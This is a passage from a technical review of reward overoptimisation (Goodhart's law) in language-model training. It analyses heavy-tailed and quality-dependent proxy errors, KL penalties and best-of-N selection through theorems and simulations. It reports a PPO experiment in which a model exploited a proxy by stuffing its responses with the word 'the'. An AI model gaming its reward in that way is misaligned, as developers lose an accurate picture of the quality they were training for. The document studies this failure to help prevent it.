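The weakness is specific to KL divergence, which takes the logarithm of the probability ratio. A penalty based on the average squared ratio, such as the chi-squared divergence, would be about a million for the first row and a hundred million for the second.

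### Would training find such a policy?

Theorem 3 proves only that these policies exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that under a fixed penalty the outcome depends on training dynamics. They think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow without limit, which might let the true reward grow too.

They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a target. Their argument is plausible but informal. They consider a policy that can vary the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the error, and how severely. With the KL divergence fixed, a policy that exploits the error more severely must either do so less often or produce lower-quality responses. Once the proxy reward is very large, lower quality barely reduces it, whereas exploiting the error less often reduces it a lot, so optimisation lowers quality.

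To see whether the pattern could occur in practice, Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model by PPO with a KL target of 0.5 nats. A reward model supplied the true reward, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. They caution that the result depends on the settings, and that clipping the reward, which some training code does by default, would have prevented it. The artificial error probably depended on quality, since filling a response with one word makes it worse. The experiment shows that PPO can find and exploit a heavy tail, but it doesn't isolate the effect of independent error.

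Another objection is that a model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so the reward has a maximum and no tail can be heavy in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues treat an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. Under that definition, the construction works until t reaches the largest available error, and it is harmless if that error is small.

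### Light tails and the limits of Theorem 4

Theorem 4 gives a much more hopeful result for light tails. If X and V are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution, then the true reward of the best policy under a KL penalty grows without limit as the penalty weight β falls to zero.

This is easy to confirm for normal distributions. The optimal policy weights each response by $e^{U/\beta}$, which is $e^{V/\beta}$ times $e^{X/\beta}$. Since $X$ and $V$ are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of $V$. The true reward is therefore the same as if the developer had optimised $V$ directly with the same $\beta$. However, the error accounts for part of the policy's KL divergence. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $U$ and $V$, a policy with a KL divergence of $K$ nats gains $\rho\,\sigma_V\sqrt{2K}$ in true reward, compared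 with $\sigma_V\sqrt{2K}$ from optimising $V$ directly.

However, the theorem fails for exponential tails. Kwa and colleagues formally define only heavy tails, and if every other tail counts as light, the theorem covers the exponential distribution. Take an error X with $P(X>x)=e^{-x}$ and a standard normal V. The optimal policy exists only if the base policy's average of $e^{U/\beta}$ is finite, and for β ≤ 1 it is infinite. Pushing the error further out then always raises the proxy reward by at least as much as it raises the penalty, so there is no optimal policy and the theorem's limit is undefined.

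When β is just above 1, the optimal policy has an average true reward of 1/β and an average error of β/(β − 1). As β falls towards 1, the average true reward rises only to one standard deviation, while the average error grows without limit. The theorem requires the stronger assumption that the tails of U are lighter than every exponential, as normal tails are. Under that assumption, the cancellation argument above proves the theorem.

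### Keeping only the highest scores

Kwa and colleagues also analyse a cruder optimiser that keeps a response only if its score is at least t. For large t this resembles best-of-N with a large N. Among the responses it keeps, the density of V is proportional to

$$f_V(v)\,P(X>t-v),$$

where $f_V$ is the density of V under the base policy. What matters is how much more easily a good response clears the threshold than a mediocre one.

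If the error has the tail $t^{-3}$, a response with V = 2 is only 1.06 times as likely to pass a threshold of 100 as one with V = 0, and only 1.0006 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10,000. With an exponential tail, it is $e^2\approx 7.4$ times as likely to pass at any threshold. With standard normal error, it is about $10^{86}$ times as likely to pass at 100, and the factor keeps growing as the threshold rises.

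Theorem 5 gives conditions under which the advantage disappears. It assumes that X and V are independent, that V has a finite mean, and that X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent draws of a subexponential X is very large, one draw almost certainly accounts for it alone. The tail of V must also be thinner than that of X by more than a factor of t, so that $t^p P(V>t)/P(X>t)$ goes to zero for some p > 1. As t grows, the average true reward of the kept responses then returns to E[V], the average without selection.

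Most of the proof shows that nothing else can happen. Typical values of V pass at nearly equal rates, as in the example, so selection barely changes their distribution. A response could also pass with a moderately large V and a moderately large X, but when X is subexponential this is much rarer than passing because of a very large X alone. Or V alone could be close to t, but this is too rare to matter because V has a thinner tail than X.

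Theorem 6 assumes that the error X is independent of the true reward V, that V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and that the tail of X falls faster than any exponential, in the sense that $P(X>t+1)/P(X>t)$ goes to zero as t grows. Then, as the threshold rises, the average true reward of the kept responses grows without limit, and for any level c, the odds that V is below c rather than above c + 1 go to zero.

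Neither theorem covers the exponential tail, where the ratio in Theorem 6 stays fixed at 1/e. In that case, the density formula implies that the selected V has density proportional to $f_V(v)e^{v}$, so its mean is 1 when V is standard normal. Threshold selection and the KL-penalised optimum therefore reach the same plateau.

Kwa and colleagues tested this by simulating best-of-N, raising N from 1 to 65,536 and averaging over 100 trials. They gave the true reward V a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions a standard deviation of 1, so at ordinary scores the proxy mainly reflected V. With normal error, V rose throughout. With log-normal error, or error from Student's t distribution with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, V usually rose at first and began to fall at an N of about 100 to 1,000. Of these six combinations of error and V distributions, one peaked much later, near the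 end of the range. It paired the t error with 5 degrees of freedom with a fairly thick-tailed V. With Lévy-distributed error, whose tail is so thick that it has no finite mean, V never rose significantly above its starting point.

### How selective can one be at a given correlation?

A developer is more likely to know how well a proxy correlates with human judgement than how the tail of its error behaves. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask how far that correlation can justify selecting by the proxy. They keep the top fraction α of candidates by score and calculate the correlation between U and V within that group as α shrinks. They call it a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation goes to zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and a strong one if the correlation turns negative, which makes further optimisation harmful.

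If the true reward V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, then above a certain proxy score the correlation between proxy and true reward is exactly zero, and the average true reward stays constant. When the overall correlation is 0.9, this range covers the top 14% of candidates by proxy score, and their average true reward is 0.86.

With normal V and X the correlation also goes to zero, but very slowly. When the overall correlation is 0.9, the correlation among the top one in a million is still around 0.4. Calling this a weak Goodhart's law is a little misleading, because the average true reward still rises by the same amount for every extra point of score. The correlation falls mainly because scores in the top group are nearly equal.

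The strong version appears when the error follows a power law, with density proportional to $x^{-b}$ above some minimum (b > 3, so that its variance is finite). Errors above x then exceed it by x/(b − 2) on average, so responses that need a larger error to pass the threshold overshoot it by more on average. Suppose b = 4 and the threshold is 10. Responses with V = 0 that pass have an average score of 15, while those with V = 1 average 14.5. Worse responses therefore tend to score higher within the selected group.

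El-Mhamdi and Hoang infer from these results, as a rule of thumb, that selecting a fraction smaller than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where ρ is the overall correlation, may be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.9 would support keeping about the top 49% of candidates (the formula gives 48%), and 0.99 about the top 14%. Keeping the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

This looks much too strict, even for power-law error. Take a uniform V and an error density proportional to $x^{-3.5}$, scaled to give a correlation of 0.9:

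| Share of candidates kept | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 49% | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.63 |

The average peaks when the developer selects about the top 10%, so stopping at 49% would lose more than a third of the available gain. The rule treats a result about orders of magnitude as an equality. Selecting too hard is still a real danger, since this proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the truth and selecting the top one in a thousand loses most of the gain. With normal error and the same correlation, there would be no turning point. A developer therefore needs to know something about the tail, as well as the correlation, to decide how selective to be.

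### Three limits when the true reward is bounded

Many true rewards have a maximum. An answer is right or wrong, and a rating stops at ten. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what happens to a bounded V when the error is independent and N grows. Let p be the density of the error, and let

$$\psi(t)=-\frac{d}{dt}\log p(t)$$

be the rate at which its logarithm falls. If ψ(t) approaches a limit λ as t grows, then the true reward at extreme scores, and with it the true reward under best-of-N, approaches

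$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[V e^{\lambda V}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda V}]}.$$

With normal error, λ is infinite and the true reward V approaches its best possible value. With Laplace error, which has an exponential tail on each side, λ is finite and V levels off between its average and its maximum. With Student's t, power-law and log-normal errors, λ is zero and V returns to the base policy's average.

This is because an extreme score can come from high true reward, large error, or both. A response with one more point of true reward needs one less point of error to reach the same score, and the smaller error is more probable by a factor of about $e^{\psi(u)}$. If ψ keeps growing, only the best responses are credible candidates for a very high score, but if ψ tends to zero, a very high score carries no information about quality.

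For example, a response might be right (V = 1) or wrong (V = 0) with equal probability. The table gives the chance that it is right, given its score, when the error is standard normal, Laplace with scale 1, or Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom.

| Score u | Normal | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

With the t error, the chance peaks at a score of about 2.3 and then falls back towards one half. Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N in this example is 11. It would be 5 with 1 degree of freedom and between 22 and 24 with 5 degrees of freedom. Tripling the size of the error lowers the peak but barely changes the score at which it occurs.

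The three cases also differ in how quickly the true reward approaches its limit as the number of samples N grows. Under normal error, the last part of the improvement takes very many samples. If V is uniform and the error has standard deviation σ, the distance from the maximum shrinks roughly as $\sigma/\sqrt{2\log N}$, so going from a thousand samples to a million removes only about 30% of it. With an exactly exponential tail, the true reward approaches its plateau quickly, and the remaining distance shrinks geometrically in N. For Student's t with ν degrees of freedom, the true reward's excess over its average eventually decays as $N^{-1/\nu}$.

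Gui and colleagues also show that if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors, a higher score never means a lower expected V, whatever the distribution of V. For any other density that is positive everywhere and reasonably smooth, there is a two-valued V whose expected value sometimes falls as the score rises.

An independent error doesn't have to be heavy-tailed to be unsafe. Suppose half of all responses are right, and a proxy scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, but a glitch adds 5 points to one response in ten, regardless of quality. The chance that best-of-N returns a right answer is 80% at N = 4, falls to 74% at N = 13 and then climbs towards 100%, because with enough samples some right answer gets the extra points too. This error is bounded and still causes a decline over a range of N that developers use, although only a heavy tail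 makes the decline permanent.

### The synthetic test

Gui and colleagues checked these predictions by simulation. They drew V from a uniform distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and tested all 54 combinations of nine kinds of error and six correlations between 0.5 and 0.95. For each combination, they ran best-of-N up to N = 512 on 20,000 sets of candidates. They counted a downturn only when the drop from the peak to N = 512 was statistically clear.

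All 24 supported downturns came from Student's t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, which produced downturns at every correlation. Normal error produced none. Laplace error produced no supported downturns, but it gave five plateaus and one case where the maximum lay at the edge of the range. Of the 30 combinations without a supported downturn, 20 rose throughout and 10 either plateaued or had their maximum at the edge of the range.

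With heavy-tailed error, raising the correlation made the downturns later and shallower, but even a correlation of 0.95 didn't remove them. This fits the theory, in which the tail determines whether the true reward eventually falls and the correlation affects when.

A rise in the true reward during a finite test can't rule out a later fall. In theory, t errors with 10 and 30 degrees of freedom also bring the true reward back to the average, but with 30 degrees of freedom it rose at every correlation, and 10 was a borderline case. At N = 512, the factor $N^{-1/\nu}$ is still 0.81 for 30 degrees of freedom, against 0.08 for 2.5. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that the true reward eventually returns to the average if even a tiny share of the errors comes from a suitable heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law. Yet with a share of one in a million, results up to N = 1,000 would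 change by at most 0.1% of the range of V.

The simulation agrees well with the theory, but this is mostly a check on the mathematics, since the simulation assumes independent error for eight of the nine kinds of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated numerically that with log-normal error the true reward rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, though they warned that the calculation might be unreliable. Log-normal error has λ = 0, so any second rise must eventually reverse.

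### Regressional or extremal?

Heavy-tailed independent error doesn't fit neatly into Manheim and Garrabrant's classification. Its cause is regressional, because the error follows the same distribution for every response, good or bad, and selecting on the score selects for luck. Kwa and colleagues present Theorem 6 as generalising the regressional formula for normal error, and Theorem 5 changes only the tail of the error distribution.

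Its effect is extremal because U and V are related differently at extreme scores than at ordinary ones. In the uniform example above, keeping fewer candidates improves the average until only the top 10% remain, then worsens it.

The cause matters more for diagnosis, because a single heavy-tailed error could produce both the early shortfall and the later fall that Gao and colleagues attribute to different kinds of Goodhart. Under best-of-N, independent error cannot bring the average true reward below the base policy's. If the average over many prompts is clearly below that level, the error must depend on the true reward.

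### When the true reward is heavy-tailed too

Some true rewards are also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent's profits. Bounding the agent's reward would remove the danger of heavy-tailed error, but would also leave the agent with no incentive to care about very large gains and losses.

Under threshold selection, the extra score comes mostly from whichever has the thicker tail, the error X or the true reward V. Theorem 5 treats X and V symmetrically, so their roles can be swapped if V has the thicker tail and meets the conditions the theorem places on X. The error of the selected responses then returns to its ordinary average, and nearly all the extra score is true reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach a matching result for power laws. Among the top candidates, the correlation between proxy and true reward approaches 1 if V has the thicker tail and turns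 negative if X does. If the two tails are identical, a very high score comes from true reward about half the time, and the average true reward still grows with the threshold.

Even when the error has the thicker tail, a heavy-tailed V can delay the decline until selection is very strong. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the density of V falls as the inverse seventh power and that of the error as the inverse 3.5th, and the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of V's. Their rule of thumb would put the danger at the top one in 256, but the decline starts at about the top one in four million.

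A KL penalty does not always keep the average of the true reward, V, near its starting point. The argument that it does relies on V being light-tailed. If V is heavy-tailed, Theorem 1 applies to it as well, and a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base policy can have an arbitrarily high average true reward. If V's lower tail is also heavy, the average can be arbitrarily low.

For language models, it is usually more natural to assume that V is bounded or light-tailed, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined also seemed to have light tails. If the error were independent of the true reward, their theorems would then imply no lasting overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed it repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on the true reward.

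## Why can light-tailed error still make the true reward fall?

Light-tailed error can make the true reward fall if the size of the error depends on how good the response is. Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in their tests, and they think this dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. They suggest that a policy optimised for high error may activate features in the reward model that people dislike, so the responses with the most error also tend to be worse.

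Kwa and colleagues mention two possible explanations besides dependence between error and true reward. A stronger search might find heavy tails that their tests missed, or OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, might have had heavy-tailed error while open models do not. Either way, the theorems on heavy tails would explain the decline directly. Dependence assumes the least, since it needs no undiscovered heavy tail and independence probably fails in practice anyway, but Kwa and colleagues did not test it.

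### An unbiased error that caps the true reward

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample showing that independence cannot be replaced with the weaker assumption that the error averages zero at every level of true reward. Let the true reward V be standard normal. The error X is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. The proxy is therefore perfect for very good and very bad responses and noisy for middling ones.

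A response can reach a high score t in two ways. It can have a true reward of t and no error, which has a density of roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$. Or it can have a middling true reward v and an error of t − v, which has a density proportional to

$$e^{-v^2/2}\,e^{-(t-v)^2/8}.$$

This shrinks only about as fast as $e^{-t^2/8}$, so at very high scores nearly every response is a middling one with a lucky error.

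Kwa and colleagues say that the average true reward of the selected responses goes to 0, but the limit appears to be 1. Expanding the square in the second exponent leaves a factor of $e^{tv/4}$, which increasingly favours the best of the middling responses as t grows. Their main point still holds, because V would have grown without limit if the error had been independent. However, the example isn't catastrophic Goodhart, since the selected responses end up one standard deviation better than the base policy's average.

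The true reward also falls steeply along the way:

| Proxy score | Average true reward at that score |
|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

Just under 2% of responses score above 4, so best-of-N reaches the dip once N is in the dozens. Fewer than one in a million score above 10, so most of the recovery is impractical to reach. If the noisy band ran from −2 to −1 instead, the same calculation would give a limit of −1, which is worse than not selecting.

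### When worse responses get noisier scores

Gui and colleagues assume that the true reward V is bounded and that, among responses with true reward v, the error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ(v). They prove that if σ is continuous and has its maximum at a single value v\*, the true reward under best-of-N approaches v\* as N grows. This holds even if v\* is the worst possible true reward.

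The proof compares how easily each level of true reward produces an extreme score u. The logarithm of the density of u among responses with true reward v is, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{u^2}{2\sigma^2(v)}+\frac{uv}{\sigma^2(v)}-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma^2(v)}-\log\sigma(v).$$

For large u the first term dominates, and v affects it only through σ. A higher true reward helps through the second term, which grows with u rather than u². If good responses have V = 1 and σ = 1, and bad ones have V = 0 and σ = 1.5, then at a score of 10 the first term favours the bad responses by about 28, while the second favours the good ones by only 10.

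If the error has the same spread at every level, the first term is equal for all responses, so the second determines which response wins. This is why ordinary normal error is safe. It also explains the limit of 1 in the previous example, where every response in the noisy band has the same error variance, so the best of them wins.

A more natural case is a proxy that exaggerates, such as U = V(1 + ε) with normal ε, where the spread of the error is proportional to the size of V. If true rewards run from −2 to 1, the worst responses have the noisiest scores, and best-of-N ends up choosing them. Gui and colleagues included this kind of error in their main simulation and found no clear downturn, but their V was symmetric around zero, so the best and worst responses were equally noisy and the second term favoured the best.

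They tested the variance result in 12 more simulations, two at each of the six correlations used in the main simulation. V was again uniform from −1.73 to 1.73, with a standard deviation of 1. In each pair, the error's spread grew with V in one simulation and shrank in the other, by a factor of about 7.4 across V's range.

When the best responses were the noisiest, the true reward was highest at N = 512, the largest value tested, in all six cases. When the worst responses were the noisiest, the true reward showed a statistically clear fall in four of the six cases. The largest drop was 1.94, nearly two standard deviations. Since V cannot exceed 1.73, it must have ended below 0, the average for a randomly chosen response. In one case where the true reward fell, the proxy still ranked responses with 83% accuracy. Because the sevenfold difference in spread is large, these simulations show that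 the effect can be severe at a practical N, but not that it is common.

A KL penalty does not remove the problem. The exact optimum multiplies each response's probability by $e^{U/\beta}$, and averaging this factor over normal error gives responses with true reward v a weight of

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{v}{\beta}+\frac{\sigma^2(v)}{2\beta^2}\Big).$$

As the penalty weight β falls, the second term takes over and the policy again moves towards the responses with the noisiest scores.

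Ruggedness could be one source of the extra noise, because a proxy that is rugged only among poor responses would have a large error variance there. But these results depend only on the spread of the error at each level of true reward, so a smooth error with the same spread would lower the true reward just as much.

### Right and wrong answers

The effect is easiest to calculate when answers are either right or wrong. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. In its main example, scores are normally distributed, with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for right answers, and mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$ for wrong ones.

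Going from one sample to two improves accuracy if a right answer usually outscores a wrong one, which for normal scores means $\mu_c>\mu_w$. At very large N, the highest-scoring sample comes from the group with the wider spread, whatever the means. So accuracy rises and then falls when right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the wider spread. If right answers instead have the lower mean and the wider spread, accuracy falls and then recovers. Accuracy rises throughout if right answers have both the higher mean and the wider spread, and falls throughout if wrong answers have both.

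The highest of N normal scores is roughly $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. Setting this equal for the two groups gives the crossover

$$N^*=\exp\!\Big(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\Big).$$

The crossover point is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread. If right answers have a mean advantage of 1 and a spread of 1, the crossover is near N = 7 when wrong answers have a spread of 1.5. It rises to about 270,000 for a spread of 1.2 and to a 22-digit number for a spread of 1.1.

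Yano and colleagues caution that N\* shows roughly where the best wrong score catches up with the best right one, and is not the exact best N. They nevertheless report that it agreed well with the best N in their synthetic tests. The agreement can be much worse, as a direct calculation shows for the same two examples, with half of all responses right:

| N | Accuracy, wrong-answer spread 1.5 | Accuracy, wrong-answer spread 1.2 |
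|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 65% | 71% |
| 100 | 45% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 72% |

With a spread of 1.5, accuracy peaks at an N of about 5, close to the formula's 7. With a spread of 1.2, it peaks at an N of about 100, thousands of times earlier than the formula suggests, although it then declines slowly. Accuracy starts to fall once a further increase in score makes an answer more likely to be wrong, which can happen long before the top-scoring answer is usually wrong. A developer who sampled up to N\* in the second example would lose accuracy and waste a lot of computation.

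The KL-penalised policy behaves similarly. With spreads of 1 and 1.5, the share of right answers under the weights above peaks at 60% when β = 1.25. For β below 0.625, most answers are wrong.

Yano and colleagues show that, even when right answers have the wider spread, the failure rate with an imperfect scorer falls only roughly as a power of N, whereas with a perfect checker it would fall exponentially.

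The same reasoning extends beyond normal scores. Gui and colleagues show that when answers are either right or wrong, which group best-of-N favours at large N depends on the ratio of the two groups' densities at the highest scores. If wrong answers have the heavier tail, best-of-N picks only wrong answers as N grows. If the tails have the same shape, it favours the group with the wider spread. The difference in average score decides the outcome only when shape and spread are both equal.

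A developer therefore can't tell from the tail of the pooled scores whether a proxy is safe. Every example so far in this section has a light-tailed proxy, yet the true reward falls in most of them. Yano and colleagues point out that a heavy-tailed proxy can keep improving results if the heavy tail is in the scores of the right answers. To tell which case applies, the developer needs scores labelled by true quality.

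### Strong, weak and benign Goodhart

Dependence does not always do harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify what can happen to the true reward of the responses scoring above a threshold as the threshold rises:

- In benign Goodhart, U and V become uncorrelated among the selected responses, but the average of V still approaches its maximum.
- In weak Goodhart, the average of V stays below some level short of the maximum.
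- In strong Goodhart, the average of V falls to its minimum.

These definitions differ from those of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who used only the correlation to separate weak from strong. Under the newer definitions, the error that is noisy only for middling responses is a weak case, because V levels off at 1 even though it has no upper limit. Normally distributed error that is noisiest for the worst responses is a strong case.

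Majka and El-Mhamdi first let V and X be jointly normal with any covariance between them. For a high threshold t,

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U>t]\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(U)}\,t.$$

The assumption that V varies more than X guarantees that the average of V has a positive slope against U, so the true reward grows without limit. Without that assumption, the slope can be negative. With variances of 1 for V and 4 for X and a covariance of −1.5, each extra point of the score U lowers the true reward by a quarter of a point on average. But then the true reward falls from the start. Joint normality makes the relation between U and the average of V a straight line, so it cannot produce a rise followed by a fall.

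They also conclude that a negative covariance is better for the true reward than a positive one. This is correct at a given score, but usually wrong at a given N. Suppose the true reward V has variance 1 and the error X has variance 0.25. The best of 1,000 responses has an average true reward of 3.03 if the covariance is 0.2 and 2.81 if it is −0.2. A positive covariance spreads the scores out, so the best of N responses has a higher score.

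Their other case is a strong one. The true reward V is exponential with mean 1, and the error is equivalent to

$$X=\eta\,(1+W/V)^{1/(b-1)},$$

where W is an independent exponential draw, η is the smallest possible error and b > 2 sets the weight of the tail. Because W is divided by V, the largest errors go to the worst responses. On its own, X has a power-law tail, with $P(X>x)=(\eta/x)^{b-1}$. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the average true reward above a high threshold t is about $(\eta/t)^{b-1}$, which goes to zero, the lowest possible value.

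A larger b makes the tail lighter, but V falls faster. With η = 1 and a threshold of 100, the average of V is about $10^{-4}$ for b = 3 and $10^{-8}$ for b = 5. This seems to be the opposite of what happens with independent error, where heavier tails bring V back to its average sooner.

The reversal largely disappears when the two cases are compared at the same N, or at the same share of responses kept, because a score of 100 is far rarer under the lighter tail. When selection is extreme, the average of V is about equal to the share kept, whatever b is. At more realistic levels, the lighter tail is much safer. Among the top one in 4,400 responses, the average of V is about 5.6 for b = 5 and about 0.0002 for b = 3. With b = 5, most of these responses score highly because their V is high.

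A lighter tail therefore delays the collapse here but doesn't prevent it, because the collapse comes from the pairing of large errors with bad responses. Changing b rescales the errors without changing which responses have the largest ones. Replacing the power with a logarithm, $X=\eta\log(1+W/V)$, also preserves their order and gives X an exponential tail with mean η. If η is greater than 1, V still goes to zero as the threshold rises, even without a heavy tail.

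### Harm without limit

If the true reward has no lower limit, dependence can make the damage unlimited too. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which −V is exponential, so the best possible response has V = 0 and much worse ones are increasingly rare. At every level of V, the error has mean zero and the same variance, but its density falls as the power

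$$4+\frac{1}{1-v}.$$

The power is 5 for the best responses and approaches 4 for terrible ones, so worse responses have slightly thicker error tails. As selection becomes stricter, the average true reward of the selected responses goes to minus infinity.

The average of V falls extremely slowly. A rough calculation suggests that keeping only responses that score at least a million times the error's scale would lower it to about −3, from −1 under the base policy. Fewer than one response in $10^{18}$ would score that high. The example therefore matters mainly as a proof that controlling the error's mean and variance at every level of quality is not enough to guarantee that the average of V won't fall.

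This error is heavy-tailed, so it can't explain why the true reward can fall with light-tailed reward models. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude more generally that over-optimisation favours the values of V with the thickest error tails. In the normal examples above, it similarly favours the values of V with the widest error spread.

### Trade-offs under limited resources

The proxy can also mislead without any random error. Kwa and colleagues note that extreme optimisation may force a trade-off between error and true reward. They cite the resource-limited scenario in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a paper that Majka and El-Mhamdi describe as a general framework for over-optimisation when resources are limited and the goal is only partly specified.

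For example, suppose a writer divides ten units of effort between accuracy $a$ and style $s$. Readers value both, so the true reward is $V=\sqrt a+\sqrt s$, but the proxy measures only style, so $U=\sqrt s$.

| Effort on accuracy | Effort on style | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 0 | 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

A writer who starts with too little style improves the true reward by following the proxy, but only until the writer divides effort evenly between style and accuracy. Beyond that point, each gain in style brings a larger loss in accuracy, and the true reward ends well below where it began. If the writer had also been wasting effort at the start, the early gains would have been larger, because style could have improved without reducing accuracy.

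The error is $-\sqrt a$, which is never positive, so it has no heavy upper tail. Both rewards are smooth, and each has a single peak. Overoptimisation can therefore occur without a heavy tail or a rugged landscape.

### Which of these are extremal Goodhart?

Extremal Goodhart requires the relation between proxy and true reward to change at extreme scores. Jointly normal error is not an example, because the relation is the same straight line at every score. A proxy that gives wrong answers both a higher average score and a wider spread is not an example either, because it is already misleading at ordinary scores.

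The writer's case qualifies, as does one where right answers score higher on average than wrong ones but their scores vary less. So do error that is noisy only for middling responses and Majka and El-Mhamdi's power-law example, where V rises with the score at first and then collapses. In each case, a higher score predicts a higher true reward over some ordinary range but a lower one further out. Gao and colleagues attribute the late decline to extremal Goodhart. That explanation is therefore compatible with light-tailed error, but it doesn't identify which of these mechanisms was responsible.

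The remedy depends on the mechanism. Averaging several scorers with independent errors should help when the problem is noise. In the example with spreads of 1 and 1.5, averaging four scorers would halve both spreads and move the formula's crossover from about 7 to about 3,000. Averaging would not help the writer's readers, because scorers that all ignore accuracy make the same mistake.

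## Does ruggedness matter when outputs are sampled and ranked?

With a fixed base policy and fixed rewards, ruggedness makes no difference to best-of-N, because the method never compares a response with its neighbours. The result depends only on the average true reward at each level of the proxy's ranking. The tail of the error, which decided the outcome when the error was independent of the true reward, also matters only through its effect on these averages.

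### The best-of-N identity

For a given prompt, let a response's score quantile u be the share of the base policy's responses that score lower. If no two responses tie, a response drawn from the base policy is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1, however the scores are distributed. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at quantile u.

A response at quantile u wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the N responses could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density $Nu^{N-1}$, and its average true reward is

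$$V_N=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) sets out this framework, in which best-of-N is one of several ways to shift weight towards high quantiles. Gui and colleagues turned it into an audit, in which an auditor collects K responses to each prompt, labels them with their true rewards and ranks them by proxy reward. If best-of-N draws N of these K responses without replacement, the response ranked j from the bottom is selected with probability $\binom{j-1}{N-1}/\binom{K}{N}$. The auditor can therefore use the same labelled responses to estimate $V_N$ for every N up to K.

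The upper end of Q is the proxy's tail calibration. Gui and colleagues summarise it by the tail excess, which is the average true reward of the top-scoring share of responses minus the average over all responses. A negative value means that the top scorers are worse, on average, than a response picked at random. Best-of-N can still decline when the value is positive, for example if Q rises to 0.9 and then falls to 0.7 at the top while the overall average is 0.5.

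### Scattering the outputs

Suppose we lay out all possible responses on a map with similar ones side by side, then move each to a random place, along with its proxy reward, its true reward and its probability under the base policy. Neighbours now have unrelated scores, so the autocorrelation along a random walk falls to about zero. A response with k neighbours has a one in k + 1 chance of being a local optimum. But Q hasn't changed, so best-of-N gives the same average true reward as before at every N.

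Conversely, a smooth proxy does not by itself prevent overoptimisation. If we rearrange the responses in order of proxy reward, the proxy rises steadily to a single peak. If best-of-100 overoptimised on the original map, it overoptimises just as badly on this one.

For best-of-N, scattering therefore refutes the claim that ruggedness itself drives the decline, without the need for an experiment. With U and V fixed, ruggedness can matter only by influencing which responses the base policy samples. Smoothing the proxy differs from scattering because it changes the scores and may change their order. It could well improve best-of-N, but it would do so by changing Q, and any other change that produced the same Q would work equally well.

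### Squashing the scores

The version of the rival explanation that blames heavy-tailed error fails a similar test. Replacing each score U with U/(1 + |U|) puts every score between −1 and 1. If the true reward is bounded, the new error is bounded too and can't be heavy-tailed. The responses stay in the same order, so best-of-N picks the same winner from every sample. In the earlier example with right and wrong answers and Student's t error with 3 degrees of freedom, the best N is 11 both before and after the replacement, and accuracy falls at larger N in both cases.

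The same holds in reverse when we stretch the scores. With independent normal error and a bounded true reward, the true reward under best-of-N never declines. Replacing U with $e^U$ makes the error heavy-tailed, but the true reward still never declines.

Squashing the score doesn't contradict the theorems on heavy tails, because they assume that the error is independent of the true reward, and squashing destroys that independence. Suppose right answers have V = 1, wrong ones have V = 0, and the squashed score lies between 0 and 1. A right answer can then only have a negative error and a wrong answer only a positive one. So the tail of the error, unlike tail calibration, depends on the scale of the score. It is informative only on a scale where the error and the true reward are independent, and a real reward model may have no such scale.

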